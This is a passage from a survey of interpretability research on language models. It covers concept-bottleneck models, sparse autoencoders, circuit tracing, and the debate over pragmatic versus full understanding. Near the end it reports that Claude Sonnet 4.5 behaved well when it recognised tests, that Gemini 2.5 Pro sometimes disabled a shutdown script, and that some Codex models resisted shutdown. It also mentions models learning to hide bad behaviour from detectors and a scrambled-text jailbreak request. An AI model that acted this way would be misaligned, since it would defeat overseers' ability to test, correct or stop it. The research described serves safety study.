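The first two terms split further into one number per concept. Changing one concept's activation at this point, with everything else fixed, changes the score by exactly the amount the sum implies.

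However, the residual is defined as whatever part of the score the concepts don't account for, so the sum would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless. That exactness is useful only if most of the score passes through the concepts and the concepts are named correctly. The architecture doesn't guarantee either condition, so training has to produce both.

### Making the model use its concepts

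Madsen and colleagues add three losses to the usual one for predicting text. The *concept loss* trains the model to detect the concepts that Atlas assigned. Atlas labels whole chunks, so the loss asks only whether a concept appears somewhere among the chunk's blanked positions. If the activations at three positions are *a*, *b* and *c*, the estimated chance that the concept appears at least once is

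1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*).

Activations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give 0.84, so one strong activation is nearly enough.

The *reconstruction loss* trains the unknown part to match what remains of the hidden state after subtracting the correct named concepts, so less is left for the residual. The *independence loss* penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, because if both carried the same information, it would be hard to divide credit for an output between them.

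Early in training the model predicts concepts poorly, so the training code often passes the correct labels to the output layer instead, then phases this out later. The code also applies dropout to the residual, randomly removing some of it so that the model learns not to depend on it. The dropout rate was 10% in pretraining and 30% in *mid-training*, a shorter second stage on 150 billion tokens.

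Madsen and colleagues wanted to remove the residual so that every prediction would go through the concepts. They kept it because, in a small-scale comparison, a model trained without it lost too much capability. Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B has only a small effect on several benchmarks. Both results can be true, because training a model without the residual is different from removing it after training, but they leave it unclear how much the model needs the residual.

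A list of nearly 135,000 contributions would be exact but useless to a reader, so in mid-training Madsen and colleagues limited each prediction to the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones. A single token can still have 160 contributions, four-fifths of them from concepts that had no name when training began.

Some of the unknown concepts get names after training. Adebayo lists one for British spelling, one for the word "you" in six languages, and one for garbled characters. These are real variables in the model's computation, which answers one objection to post-hoc explanation. But someone still has to inspect the trained model to work out what they mean, much as researchers do with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

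### What the four measures show

Madsen and colleagues report that all four of their interpretability measures improve as models grow. For Steerling-8B, they give values after pretraining, after mid-training, and after a final stage of training on instructions and answers.

| Measure | Better | Pretrained | Mid-trained | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss: does the model detect the right concepts? | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
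| Independence loss: do the known and unknown parts overlap? | Lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution: how much of the score avoids the residual? | Higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment: do concepts favour related words? (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The low concept loss is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because almost every concept is absent from any given chunk. On held-out text, Atlas assigns roughly eight of its 33,732 labels to each chunk. A model that ignored the text and gave every label the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0022. Guide Labs reports a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, and guessing would give 50%.

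Concept contribution compares the sizes of the three parts of a token's score, ignoring their signs:

contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

Suppose the known concepts add 2.0 to a token's score, the unknown concepts subtract 1.5, and the residual adds 0.5. The magnitudes total 4.0, and the known and unknown concepts together supply 3.5 of that, so the contribution is 0.875. The known concepts alone supply only half the total. If the three parts were 0.1, 3.4 and 0.5, the contribution would still be 0.875, but the known concepts would supply just 2.5% of the total. So the mid-trained model's value of 0.876 means that the residual plays a fairly small part in its predictions, not that known concepts explain 88% of them.

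Madsen and colleagues measure alignment by finding the tokens whose scores a concept's vector raises most and having Mistral-Small rate how well they match the concept's name. For "academic publishers", words like "Wiley" and "ISBN" would count as good matches. Steerling-8B's average ratings fall between "partially" and "mostly" representing the concept. The first value is encouraging because no pretraining loss directly rewarded this match. However, Mistral-Small also wrote the concept names, so it is not an independent judge.

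The independence loss got worse in the last stage, rising to 2.863. Madsen and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that questions and answers may contain different concepts, whereas neighbouring chunks of ordinary text tend to share them.

### Tracing an output to its sources

The concept module ranks concepts for a chunk of generated text by adding up each concept's contributions to the chunk's tokens. Guide Labs uses separate methods to trace the chunk to the prompt and to the training data.

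To score each word in the prompt, the software moves the word's vector in small steps from the blank marker to its actual value, measures how sensitive the output is at each step, and combines the measurements. This is an existing method, integrated gradients, with a better starting point than the usual zeros. Training included blanks and real words but not the mixtures in between, so the validity condition supports this procedure less firmly than it supports deleting a word outright.

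The third kind of tracing finds training text that resembles the output. A small network translates the model's internal state for a chunk into the coordinates of a separate text-embedding model, and a search returns the nearest of about 11 billion stored chunks. Madsen and colleagues say that this measures similarity, not causation. To show that a document influenced an output, they would have to estimate what the model would have produced without it, which they consider intractable at this scale. The search may return documents that had no effect and miss ones that did. Adebayo's claim that users can trace which documents "drove" an output therefore goes further than this method allows.

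### Steering

If the concepts are part of the computation, changing them should change what the model writes. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives several examples. One prompt starts a list of things to know before beginning an unnamed activity. Without steering, the model writes advice on installing a game on a Mac. By adding the vector for a different concept, a user can make the model respond to the same prompt with text on another subject, such as landlord and tenant law.

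Nguyen also ran a larger test, with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Mistral-Small, or a closely related model, rated how strongly the concept appeared and how well the text read. Steering raised a combined score from 0.029 to 0.997. The test did not compare steering with simply asking for the concept in the prompt.

Madsen and colleagues made that comparison on the pretrained model, using 72 concepts. A language model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either average is low.

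| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but it damaged the writing, so prompting had the better combined score. About a third of the concepts, the less frequent ones, never activated at any steering strength.

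The steering method helps explain this failure. The software adds a concept's vector in the transformer layers before the concept module, and the rest of the network must then carry the change forward. Pretraining had included nothing like this, so the intervention did not meet the report's own validity condition. The exact sum at the output did not help, because it describes only the last step.

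Madsen and colleagues therefore included steering in mid-training. They prepared about 400 million tokens with token-level labels, and in four short phases they added a concept's vector wherever the text expressed that concept. One new loss trained the model to activate the concept in the module, and another trained it to raise the probability of the concept's characteristic words.

The combined score for steering rose to 1.148, close to the 1.156 for prompting. But the prompting score comes from the pretrained model, and mid-training may have improved the response to prompts too, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is now better. Practice at steering may also not account for the whole gain. In a shorter experiment that varied only the steering phases, mid-training scored 1.088 without them and 1.189 with them, mostly because the text read better. General benchmark scores hardly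 changed.

When Madsen and colleagues tried to suppress a concept for academic publishing by subtracting it, the scores of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose, because the concept's vector had been lowering them. Their method now lowers only the scores of words that the concept's vector raises.

Nguyen argues that steering has advantages these scores don't measure. Hostile users can override instructions in a prompt, and a prompt doesn't show which internal mechanism produced the result. Adebayo makes the boldest claim, that suppressing concepts cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger effect than finetuning on 10,000 labelled examples. He doesn't describe the test in his essay. Such a result would support building concepts in more strongly than the scores for adding them do, because finetuning is one of the main ways developers already try to make models safer.

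## The case for explaining existing dense models instead

Gao et al. and Madsen et al. both want to see a new kind of model trained, but most interpretability researchers start from the models people already use. Those models are dense, so anyone who wants to know how a frontier model works today has to study a dense one. Developers also keep releasing better dense models, and explaining a finished model doesn't make it less capable.

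Explaining an existing dense model also has a scaling problem. The model can be any size, but a larger model needs a larger tool to explain it, and whatever the tool misses stays unexplained.

Supporters disagree about how much of a model they need to explain. Some want to break a trained model's whole computation into parts a person can follow. Others think a partial explanation is enough if it helps solve a particular safety problem.

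### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the reason neurons are hard to read, a model's features are still there, stored along overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separate network that tries to recover those directions. It takes an activation vector *x* from one place in the model and describes it using a much larger number of learned features. An *encoder* computes how active each feature is:

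*fᵢ* = ReLU(*eᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*)

A *decoder* then rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its activation:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *eᵢ* is the pattern that detects feature *i*, *dᵢ* is the feature's direction, and *bᵢ* and *b* are learned constants. Training adjusts all of them to minimise the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁‖*d*₁‖ + *f*₂‖*d*₂‖ + …)

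The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises feature activations, which pushes most features to zero on any given input, and λ sets the balance between the two. The second term multiplies each activation by the length of *dᵢ* because training could otherwise lower the penalty by halving every activation and doubling the length of every *dᵢ*, which would leave the rebuilt vector unchanged.

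The three-arrow readout from the first section becomes a tiny autoencoder if the same arrows also serve as the decoder. It rebuilds the stored vector exactly when one feature is active. When two are active, both readings are half what they should be, so the rebuilt vector points in the right direction but is half as long as the original, and the missing half is the reconstruction error.

Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first found readable features this way in a one-layer transformer. The main worry was that the method would fail on larger models. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the middle layer of the production version of Claude 3 Sonnet, training autoencoders of three sizes.

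| Features | Share never active in 10 million tokens | Features in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. Many of the features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to sarcasm, errors in code or deception. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoders had trained only on text. Turning features up or down changed Claude's output in ways that matched their labels. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the more alarming features, because a feature for lying shows that a model can represent lies but doesn't show that it tells them.

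Templeton and colleagues also fitted scaling laws for autoencoders, whose training compute is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Over the range they tested, the loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, and the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. But the loss is only a proxy for what researchers want, and the team acknowledged that it had no rigorous way to test whether the features captured the model's computation. Anthropic also keeps the size of Claude 3 Sonnet secret, so outsiders cannot say how much compute the explanation took relative to the model.

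The study showed that autoencoders could be applied to a production model. However, Claude 3 Sonnet was Anthropic's medium-sized model, and the autoencoders described the contents of only one layer. They did not show how the model produced or used those contents.

### From features to steps

A *transcoder* imitates an MLP. It takes the MLP's input and approximates the MLP's output, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs its own input. Most of the transcoder's features are inactive on any given input, so a researcher can replace thousands of unreadable neurons with a few active features and study how those features affect one another.

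Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a version in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They call it a cross-layer transcoder. If *a* stands for the feature activations at each layer and *D* for the decoder matrices, the imitation of the MLP output at layer 3 is

*ŷ*₃ = *D*₁→₃ *a*₁ + *D*₂→₃ *a*₂ + *D*₃→₃ *a*₃

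The extra connections make the explanations shorter. Models often strengthen the same idea over several layers, and an ordinary transcoder needs a new feature at each one. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer.

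A cross-layer transcoder is larger than an ordinary transcoder, which has one output vector per feature. Ameisen and colleagues' research model has 17 layers with MLPs, so a feature in the first has 17 output vectors, one for each layer, and a feature in the last has one. If every layer has the same number of features, the average is nine output vectors per feature. Ameisen and colleagues accept that the tool can take substantial resources to build, but argue that researchers can then use it for every later question about the model.

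They use the trained transcoder to build an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how the model reached one output on one prompt.

1. The software runs the original model on the prompt and records its attention patterns, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one. It holds these fixed from then on, along with the scaling factors that keep activations in a normal range.
2. It replaces the MLPs with the transcoder. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, it adds the difference back as an *error node*. The rebuilt model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
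3. It draws an edge between every pair of nodes where one directly affects the other. The nodes are active features, input tokens, errors and possible output tokens. The strength of an edge is the source's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. Because step 1 removed the other nonlinearities, the total input to any feature is simply the sum of its incoming edges.
4. It removes the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.
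5. A researcher labels the remaining features, groups similar ones by hand, and tests the resulting story by changing features in the original model.

The exact match in step 2 is less impressive than it sounds, because the error nodes contain whatever the features miss, much like the residual in Steerling-8B.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues' graph for the prompt "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a clear example of the method. The model uses one path to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work on the last digits, rather than adding column by column and carrying the one. In the second path, a feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. The paths meet near the end, where "about 92" and "ends in 5" together give 95.

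The "6 and 9" feature is an intermediate step that the network's design makes necessary. Suppose a single feature tried to detect every pair of numbers that sums to 5. Before the nonlinearity, its input is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. The input for 1+4 plus the input for 2+3 must therefore equal the input for 1+3 plus the input for 2+4, because both totals contain the same four amounts. If the feature is active for both correct pairs, it must also be active for at least one of the wrong ones. The model therefore needs one layer of features that recognise particular combinations and another that groups those with the same sum.

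The researchers checked the graph by reversing the sign of selected features. When they reversed the features for the final 6, Claude confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected if a separate path handles size, and the new last digit is what 9+9 would give. But when they reversed the features for the 9, Claude answered 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning. The experiment supports the division into two paths better than any exact account of the digits. Most of their tests are similarly coarse, because they usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect.

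### How much the transcoders capture

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on their small 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Largest transcoder | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

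Adding features to the transcoder reduced the error for each model. But the error was nearly twice as high for Haiku as for the other model, even though Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features and used more of them at once. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison suggests that a transcoder has to grow considerably to explain a more capable model equally well.

A more demanding test leaves out the error nodes and runs the transcoder in place of the MLPs. On the research model, the largest transcoder then chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the researchers kept only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. Still, errors build up from layer to layer in the rebuilt model, and its output often differs from the original's.

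Two scores measure how complete a graph is. *Completeness* is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens, with errors making up the rest. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without reaching an error, which makes it the stricter score. If errors supply 10% of the input at every step, completeness is 0.9, but only about 66% of the influence can be traced back through four steps without reaching an error. For one example prompt in the research model, the cross-layer graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph from ordinary transcoders had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. Adding features raised both scores, with diminishing returns.

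Other groups have taken up the method. Anthropic released an open-source library for making the graphs in 2025. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues brought together researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, to replicate and extend the work. Ordinary models lend themselves to this shared effort because anyone with an open model's weights can try to explain it.

### What the graphs leave out

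The errors in a graph may fall where an explanation matters most. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user asks Claude to write a password-stealing program, scrambling the letters to disguise the request, and Claude refuses. Almost every node on the scrambled words in the graph is an error, so nobody can trace how the model recognised the danger. Transcoders learn from typical text and tend to do badly on unusual text, which people trying to get round a model's safeguards often use. An average score therefore probably overstates how much a graph would explain about an attack.

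Attention leaves a different kind of gap. The graphs show what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved, because the software fixes the attention patterns in advance. Ameisen and colleagues give the model a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model answered "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it omits the interesting step, in which the model looked for a word that had previously followed "Aunt". When Claude correctly chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise didn't show how Claude identified the right date.

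The same method would miss half of the string-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues found. It could show the type of quotation mark being carried from the start of the string to the end, but not the quote detector that determines which token the attention head attends to. To explain attention fully, the method would have to consider pairs of features, one from each of two tokens. With 235 active features per token, there could be about 55,000 pairs for every two tokens. Ameisen and colleagues wrote that their graphs were essentially useless in many cases where the important computation happened in attention.

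Each graph also describes only one prompt. Researchers would prefer a wiring diagram that applies to all prompts, and in principle they can compute a fixed weight between any two transcoder features. However, millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap, as the three arrows did. Features that never occur together can therefore have large weights between them that don't affect the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues got clearer results by giving more importance to pairs of features that are often active together, but this hides cases where one feature keeps another inactive. Their best general diagram covers only the addition of numbers below 100.

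Inactive features are also a problem in the graphs for single prompts. Claude has features that promote declining to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model invented a fact, a researcher needs to know why those features were inactive, but a graph normally shows only active ones. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about "Michael Batkin", a made-up person, a method that works when someone already has a suspicion to test.

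Larger transcoders can make general explanations harder to find. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and the features became narrower as the transcoder grew. Researchers can group the narrow features by hand, but this takes a lot of work and loses detail. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

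Gao and colleagues raise an objection that would remain even if these gaps closed. They argue that such methods make circuits readable by packing complicated, partly understood computations into single parts, so a circuit may reflect the researchers' choice of parts as well as the model. The Copenhagen example supports this. Ameisen and colleagues report that the chain removed by the cross-layer transcoder included Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another. If these features also reinforce one another in the original model, the shorter explanation is easier to read because it omits part of the model's computation.

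### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids choosing features from activations. It splits the trained weights themselves into a sum of simpler components:

*W* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₃ + …

Parameter decomposition tries to split an existing network's weights into components, only a few of which matter on any given input. Removing the others should leave the output almost unchanged. Each component can spread across many weights, so the method looks for meaningful combinations of connections, whereas Gao and colleagues train a network in which single connections are meaningful. Because the components add up to the original weights, the method does not need a substitute network that imitates the model's layers.

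In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) lists attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition among promising approaches. Gao, the weight-sparse study's lead author, also mentions a sparse autoencoder variant that might produce sparse circuits without training a new model from scratch.

### Settling for partial understanding

By 2025, some of the field's leading researchers no longer believed that anyone would fully decompose a large model. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considered the most ambitious version of the field probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. That December, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal.

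The team now starts with a safety problem, such as models that behave differently when tested. It then picks a *proxy task*, a measurable version of the problem in a current model, and tries the simplest methods first. It uses a more complicated method only if that method outperforms the simple ones.

Disappointment with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them, mainly trying to reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. It succeeded but couldn't judge how much the improvement mattered, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. Practical tests were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built on readable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Attempts to make models forget specific knowledge also went poorly. The statement cites one success by other researchers, a detector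 for personal information, although the autoencoder was outperformed on English text.

The team still rates autoencoders highly for finding things nobody thought to look for. For example, autoencoders helped show that models represent whether they know facts about a person. But once researchers know what they want to study, the team advises them to collect examples of it and use a simpler method. The team also saw no sign that the remaining error would go away. Larger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones missed, so the error contains real information as well as noise.

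Its main example of the alternative comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk about the change of course, uses the same case.

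This was a success on a production model, and it required very little understanding of how the model works. The result needs some caution because a direction for "this is a test" might also represent ideas about misbehaviour, so subtracting it could cause the behaviour the researchers were trying to reveal. The Google DeepMind team doubts this happened but considers it important to rule out.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes an example that used no internal evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. Once the prompt stated clearly that shutdown came first, the model always complied. In another group's tests, however, some of OpenAI's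 Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The example supports trying simple methods first, but it is weak evidence for explaining dense networks, because nobody had to examine the model's internals.

The same statement only briefly covers models built to be interpretable. It reports some progress but no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for frontier models, and it gives no cost estimates. This judgement fits weight-sparse models, whose developers agree with it. But the statement appeared two months before Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, so it cannot count as an assessment of concept modules at 8 billion parameters.

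The team shifted its emphasis but still calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several. Three weeks after the shift, Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, a new set of interpretability tools for its open Gemma models.

### The defence of full understanding

Gao's essay, a personal view, appeared days after the Google DeepMind statement. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He expects the difference to matter most when competing explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model that is scheming acts just like one that isn't. He also argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a different kind of model.

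Gao rejects the idea that ambitious work lacks clear measures of success. Researchers can write an explanation of when a feature is active, replace the real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and measure how much worse the model performs. They can run similarly strict tests on whole circuits. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests available, so researchers use weaker ones and can make progress by moving to stricter ones. The field therefore does have something to measure, though the zero scores show that it is still far from its goal.

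As evidence of progress, Gao compares his group's circuits with a well-known one from 2022, which explained a simple behaviour using more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. The circuits in his group's sparse models explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because his group trained new models that were easier to read while the earlier researchers explained an existing one. The improvement is therefore better evidence for sparse training than for decomposing dense models. He considers Anthropic's circuit tracing part of the same ambitious programme, but says it gives up some rigour to reach larger models.

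A commenter on Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a related criticism, arguing that nobody can plan a major breakthrough by working backwards from its uses and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their research that way. The team had already granted that curiosity-driven research might produce the most important discoveries, but said that researchers tend to do too much of it because they enjoy it.

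A commenter on Gao's essay asked what full understanding would mean, since no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even if it meant only being able to answer any one question given plenty of time, a researcher would have to examine the whole network to be certain that no hidden structure overturns the answer. This is especially difficult in dense models because of *self-repair*, in which other components make up for one that a researcher has removed. The commenter saw little reason to call the goal ambitious if it is only to be more reliable than simpler methods.

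Another reply defended Gao's side by considering what happens after a partial method succeeds. Once developers have a signal for bad behaviour, they will be tempted to train or select models that don't trigger it, and some of those models may only have learned to hide the behaviour. A deeper explanation could let developers find and correct the cause, and it might be harder to evade. The value of partial understanding may therefore depend on developers keeping the signal out of training, whatever tool they use.

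## How large interpretable models have been built

In 2022 Anthropic trained a language model with a design intended to make its neurons readable. The model had about 50 billion parameters, six times as many as Steerling-8B, and predicted text as well as an ordinary model of the same size. But it lacked most of the improvement in readability that smaller versions had shown.

### Softmax linear units

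The experiment came shortly before the same group published its toy models of superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed only the nonlinear function inside each MLP. The usual function acts on each neuron separately, so a network can spread a feature over many neurons without penalty. The replacement, SoLU, makes the neurons compete:

SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

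Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by its share.

| Values of four neurons | After SoLU (approximate) |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) |

A feature that has its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread thinly over several neurons shrinks. This pushes training toward giving important features their own neurons.

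On its own, the change made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss, because a network can represent fewer features if it can't share neurons between them.

Elhage and colleagues then removed the penalty by adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU. LayerNorm is a standard step that shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries have an average of zero and a fixed spread. The team trained models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters, and each performed like an ordinary model between 5% smaller and 5% larger. The largest matched an ordinary model 1% larger. Training slowed by less than 1%.

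The researchers had hoped the extra LayerNorm step would keep activations in a suitable range and make training easier. But they came to believe that it probably let superposition back in, and that this explained at least part of the recovery.

For example, a feature on one neuron might be (4, 0, 0, 0), and a feature spread over two might be (1, 1, 0, 0). After SoLU, the first vector has a length of about 3.8 and the second about 0.5. A researcher inspecting the neurons at this point would notice the first and could easily overlook the second. LayerNorm then gives both vectors a length of 2, so the rest of the network receives them at equal strength.

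The same holds for any input. Softmax divides every entry by one common total, and LayerNorm cancels any factor that all the entries share, so

LayerNorm(SoLU(*x*)) = LayerNorm(*x* × exp(*x*)).

The exponential still favours large values over small ones within the same vector, so some features align with single neurons. But a feature spread across neurons can pass through whenever no strongly active neuron suppresses it.

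One member of the team looked for this effect in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that account. After LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. He sorted the examples informally and knew which were which, so the evidence is only suggestive. Elhage and colleagues warned that anyone who looked only at the activations before LayerNorm might wrongly think they had seen all the features. They still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many neurons that they previously could not, particularly in the first layer.

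### The gain that faded at 50 billion parameters

To measure interpretability, team members judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at passages that strongly activated it, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, which has 50 billion parameters, the share was 42%, compared with 33% for the ordinary model. With 60 neurons examined per model, that difference is about five neurons and could easily be due to chance.

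Elhage and colleagues didn't know why the benefit shrank. Neurons in larger models may represent subtler concepts that take more than two minutes to recognise, or something about training very deep networks may weaken SoLU's effect. They later lost confidence in the measure. A neuron can respond to one concept when strongly active and to many others when weakly active, and a design that rewards large activations may improve only the strong responses, which are the ones people look at.

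This case matters to any claim that large models can be made interpretable without losing performance. Matching an ordinary model's performance doesn't show that the readable parts produce that performance, because the network may still do some of its computation through an unreadable route. In SoLU models that route was accidental and hard to see. Steerling-8B's residual channel could serve the same purpose, but its developers built it deliberately and measure how much passes through it. The experiment also shows that a favourable trend can end quickly as models grow. The benefit was still strong at 12 billion parameters but had mostly gone at 50 billion, only about four times larger.

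### Three early designs at small scale

Other groups tried more thorough redesigns on much smaller models. In 2023, Hewitt and colleagues introduced the Backpack model, which gives every word in its vocabulary several fixed *sense vectors* and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words so far. Each sense therefore pushes the prediction in the same direction wherever it appears, and a person can read or edit that direction. An ordinary transformer, which remains opaque, computes the weights. A Backpack with 170 million parameters predicted text about as well as the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

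In the same year, Tamkin and colleagues introduced codebook features, which replace each activation vector at chosen points in the network with the sum of a few vectors, called codes, from a fixed codebook. A researcher can then describe the network's state as a short list of codes and look up where each code appears. Tamkin and colleagues applied this to language models of up to 410 million parameters, with a modest loss of performance.

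CRATE is a "white-box" transformer whose layers are derived mathematically, each as one step towards an explicit objective for a good representation. Roughly, the objective is that tokens should fall into a few compact groups and use few active units. The derivation explains what each operation is for, but someone must still work out what any particular neuron has learned. CRATE's developers tested it mainly on images, but neurons in small language versions have been easier to interpret than those in comparable ordinary transformers.

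### Hundreds of thousands of experts

Mixtures of experts are another way to separate concepts. An ordinary mixture has so few experts that each must cover many unrelated subjects. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) used 262,144 experts per layer, hoping each would specialise in one thing.

Storing that many separate experts would take too much memory. In an earlier design with a hidden dimension of 2,048, a million experts of one neuron each would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer. Monet instead builds each expert from two halves. A layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and any first half can combine with any second, giving 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. Quadrupling the number of experts only doubles the number of halves to store. For each token, a router scores the two sets of halves separately and multiplies the scores to get the weight of each combination.

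Because of this saving, the experts share parts of the network. Each half belongs to 512 experts, so a label for one expert describes a combination of shared parts. The labels can also oversimplify what an expert responds to. Park and colleagues label one expert in their 1.4-billion-parameter model "Chemical Compounds", and many of its strongest examples involve compounds such as sulphur dioxide. Others are names like "Formula F2", so the expert may respond to letters and numbers in formula-like names.

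Park and colleagues trained Monet models with 850 million, 1.4 billion and 4.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and compared them with slightly smaller dense models trained on the same amount of text. The better version of Monet scored 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points lower on average across eight benchmarks. With five worked examples before each question, the gap was 0.7 to 0.8 points for the two smaller sizes and 1.7 for the largest. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the results show no sign that the gap disappears as the models grow.

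*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) introduces MoE-X, a model based on the observation that wide networks with sparse activations tend to be easier to interpret. Training a very wide network directly takes too much compute, so MoE-X uses a mixture of experts, which needs less because it behaves like one wide layer with most of its neurons switched off. Yang, Venhoff and Khakzar tested MoE-X on chess and ordinary text and reported performance comparable to dense models, with better interpretability than sparse autoencoders gave. On text, it predicted better than GPT-2, which was released in 2019.

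Ordinary mixtures of experts may get some of this benefit without any special design. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested twelve models to see how well a single neuron could detect a given concept. In mixtures of experts, one neuron often did almost as well as a larger group, whereas dense models usually needed several. The paper also reports that the effect was cleaner in models that use fewer experts at once. These findings support the prediction from the toy-model work that mixtures of experts would show less superposition, but they don't settle it, because a neuron that detects one concept well in a test might also respond to something the test left out.

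If the result holds for the largest mixture-of-experts models, some frontier models may already have more readable neurons than dense models of similar ability. Their neurons would still be densely connected, so this alone would not make their circuits small enough to draw.

### Predictions built from training examples

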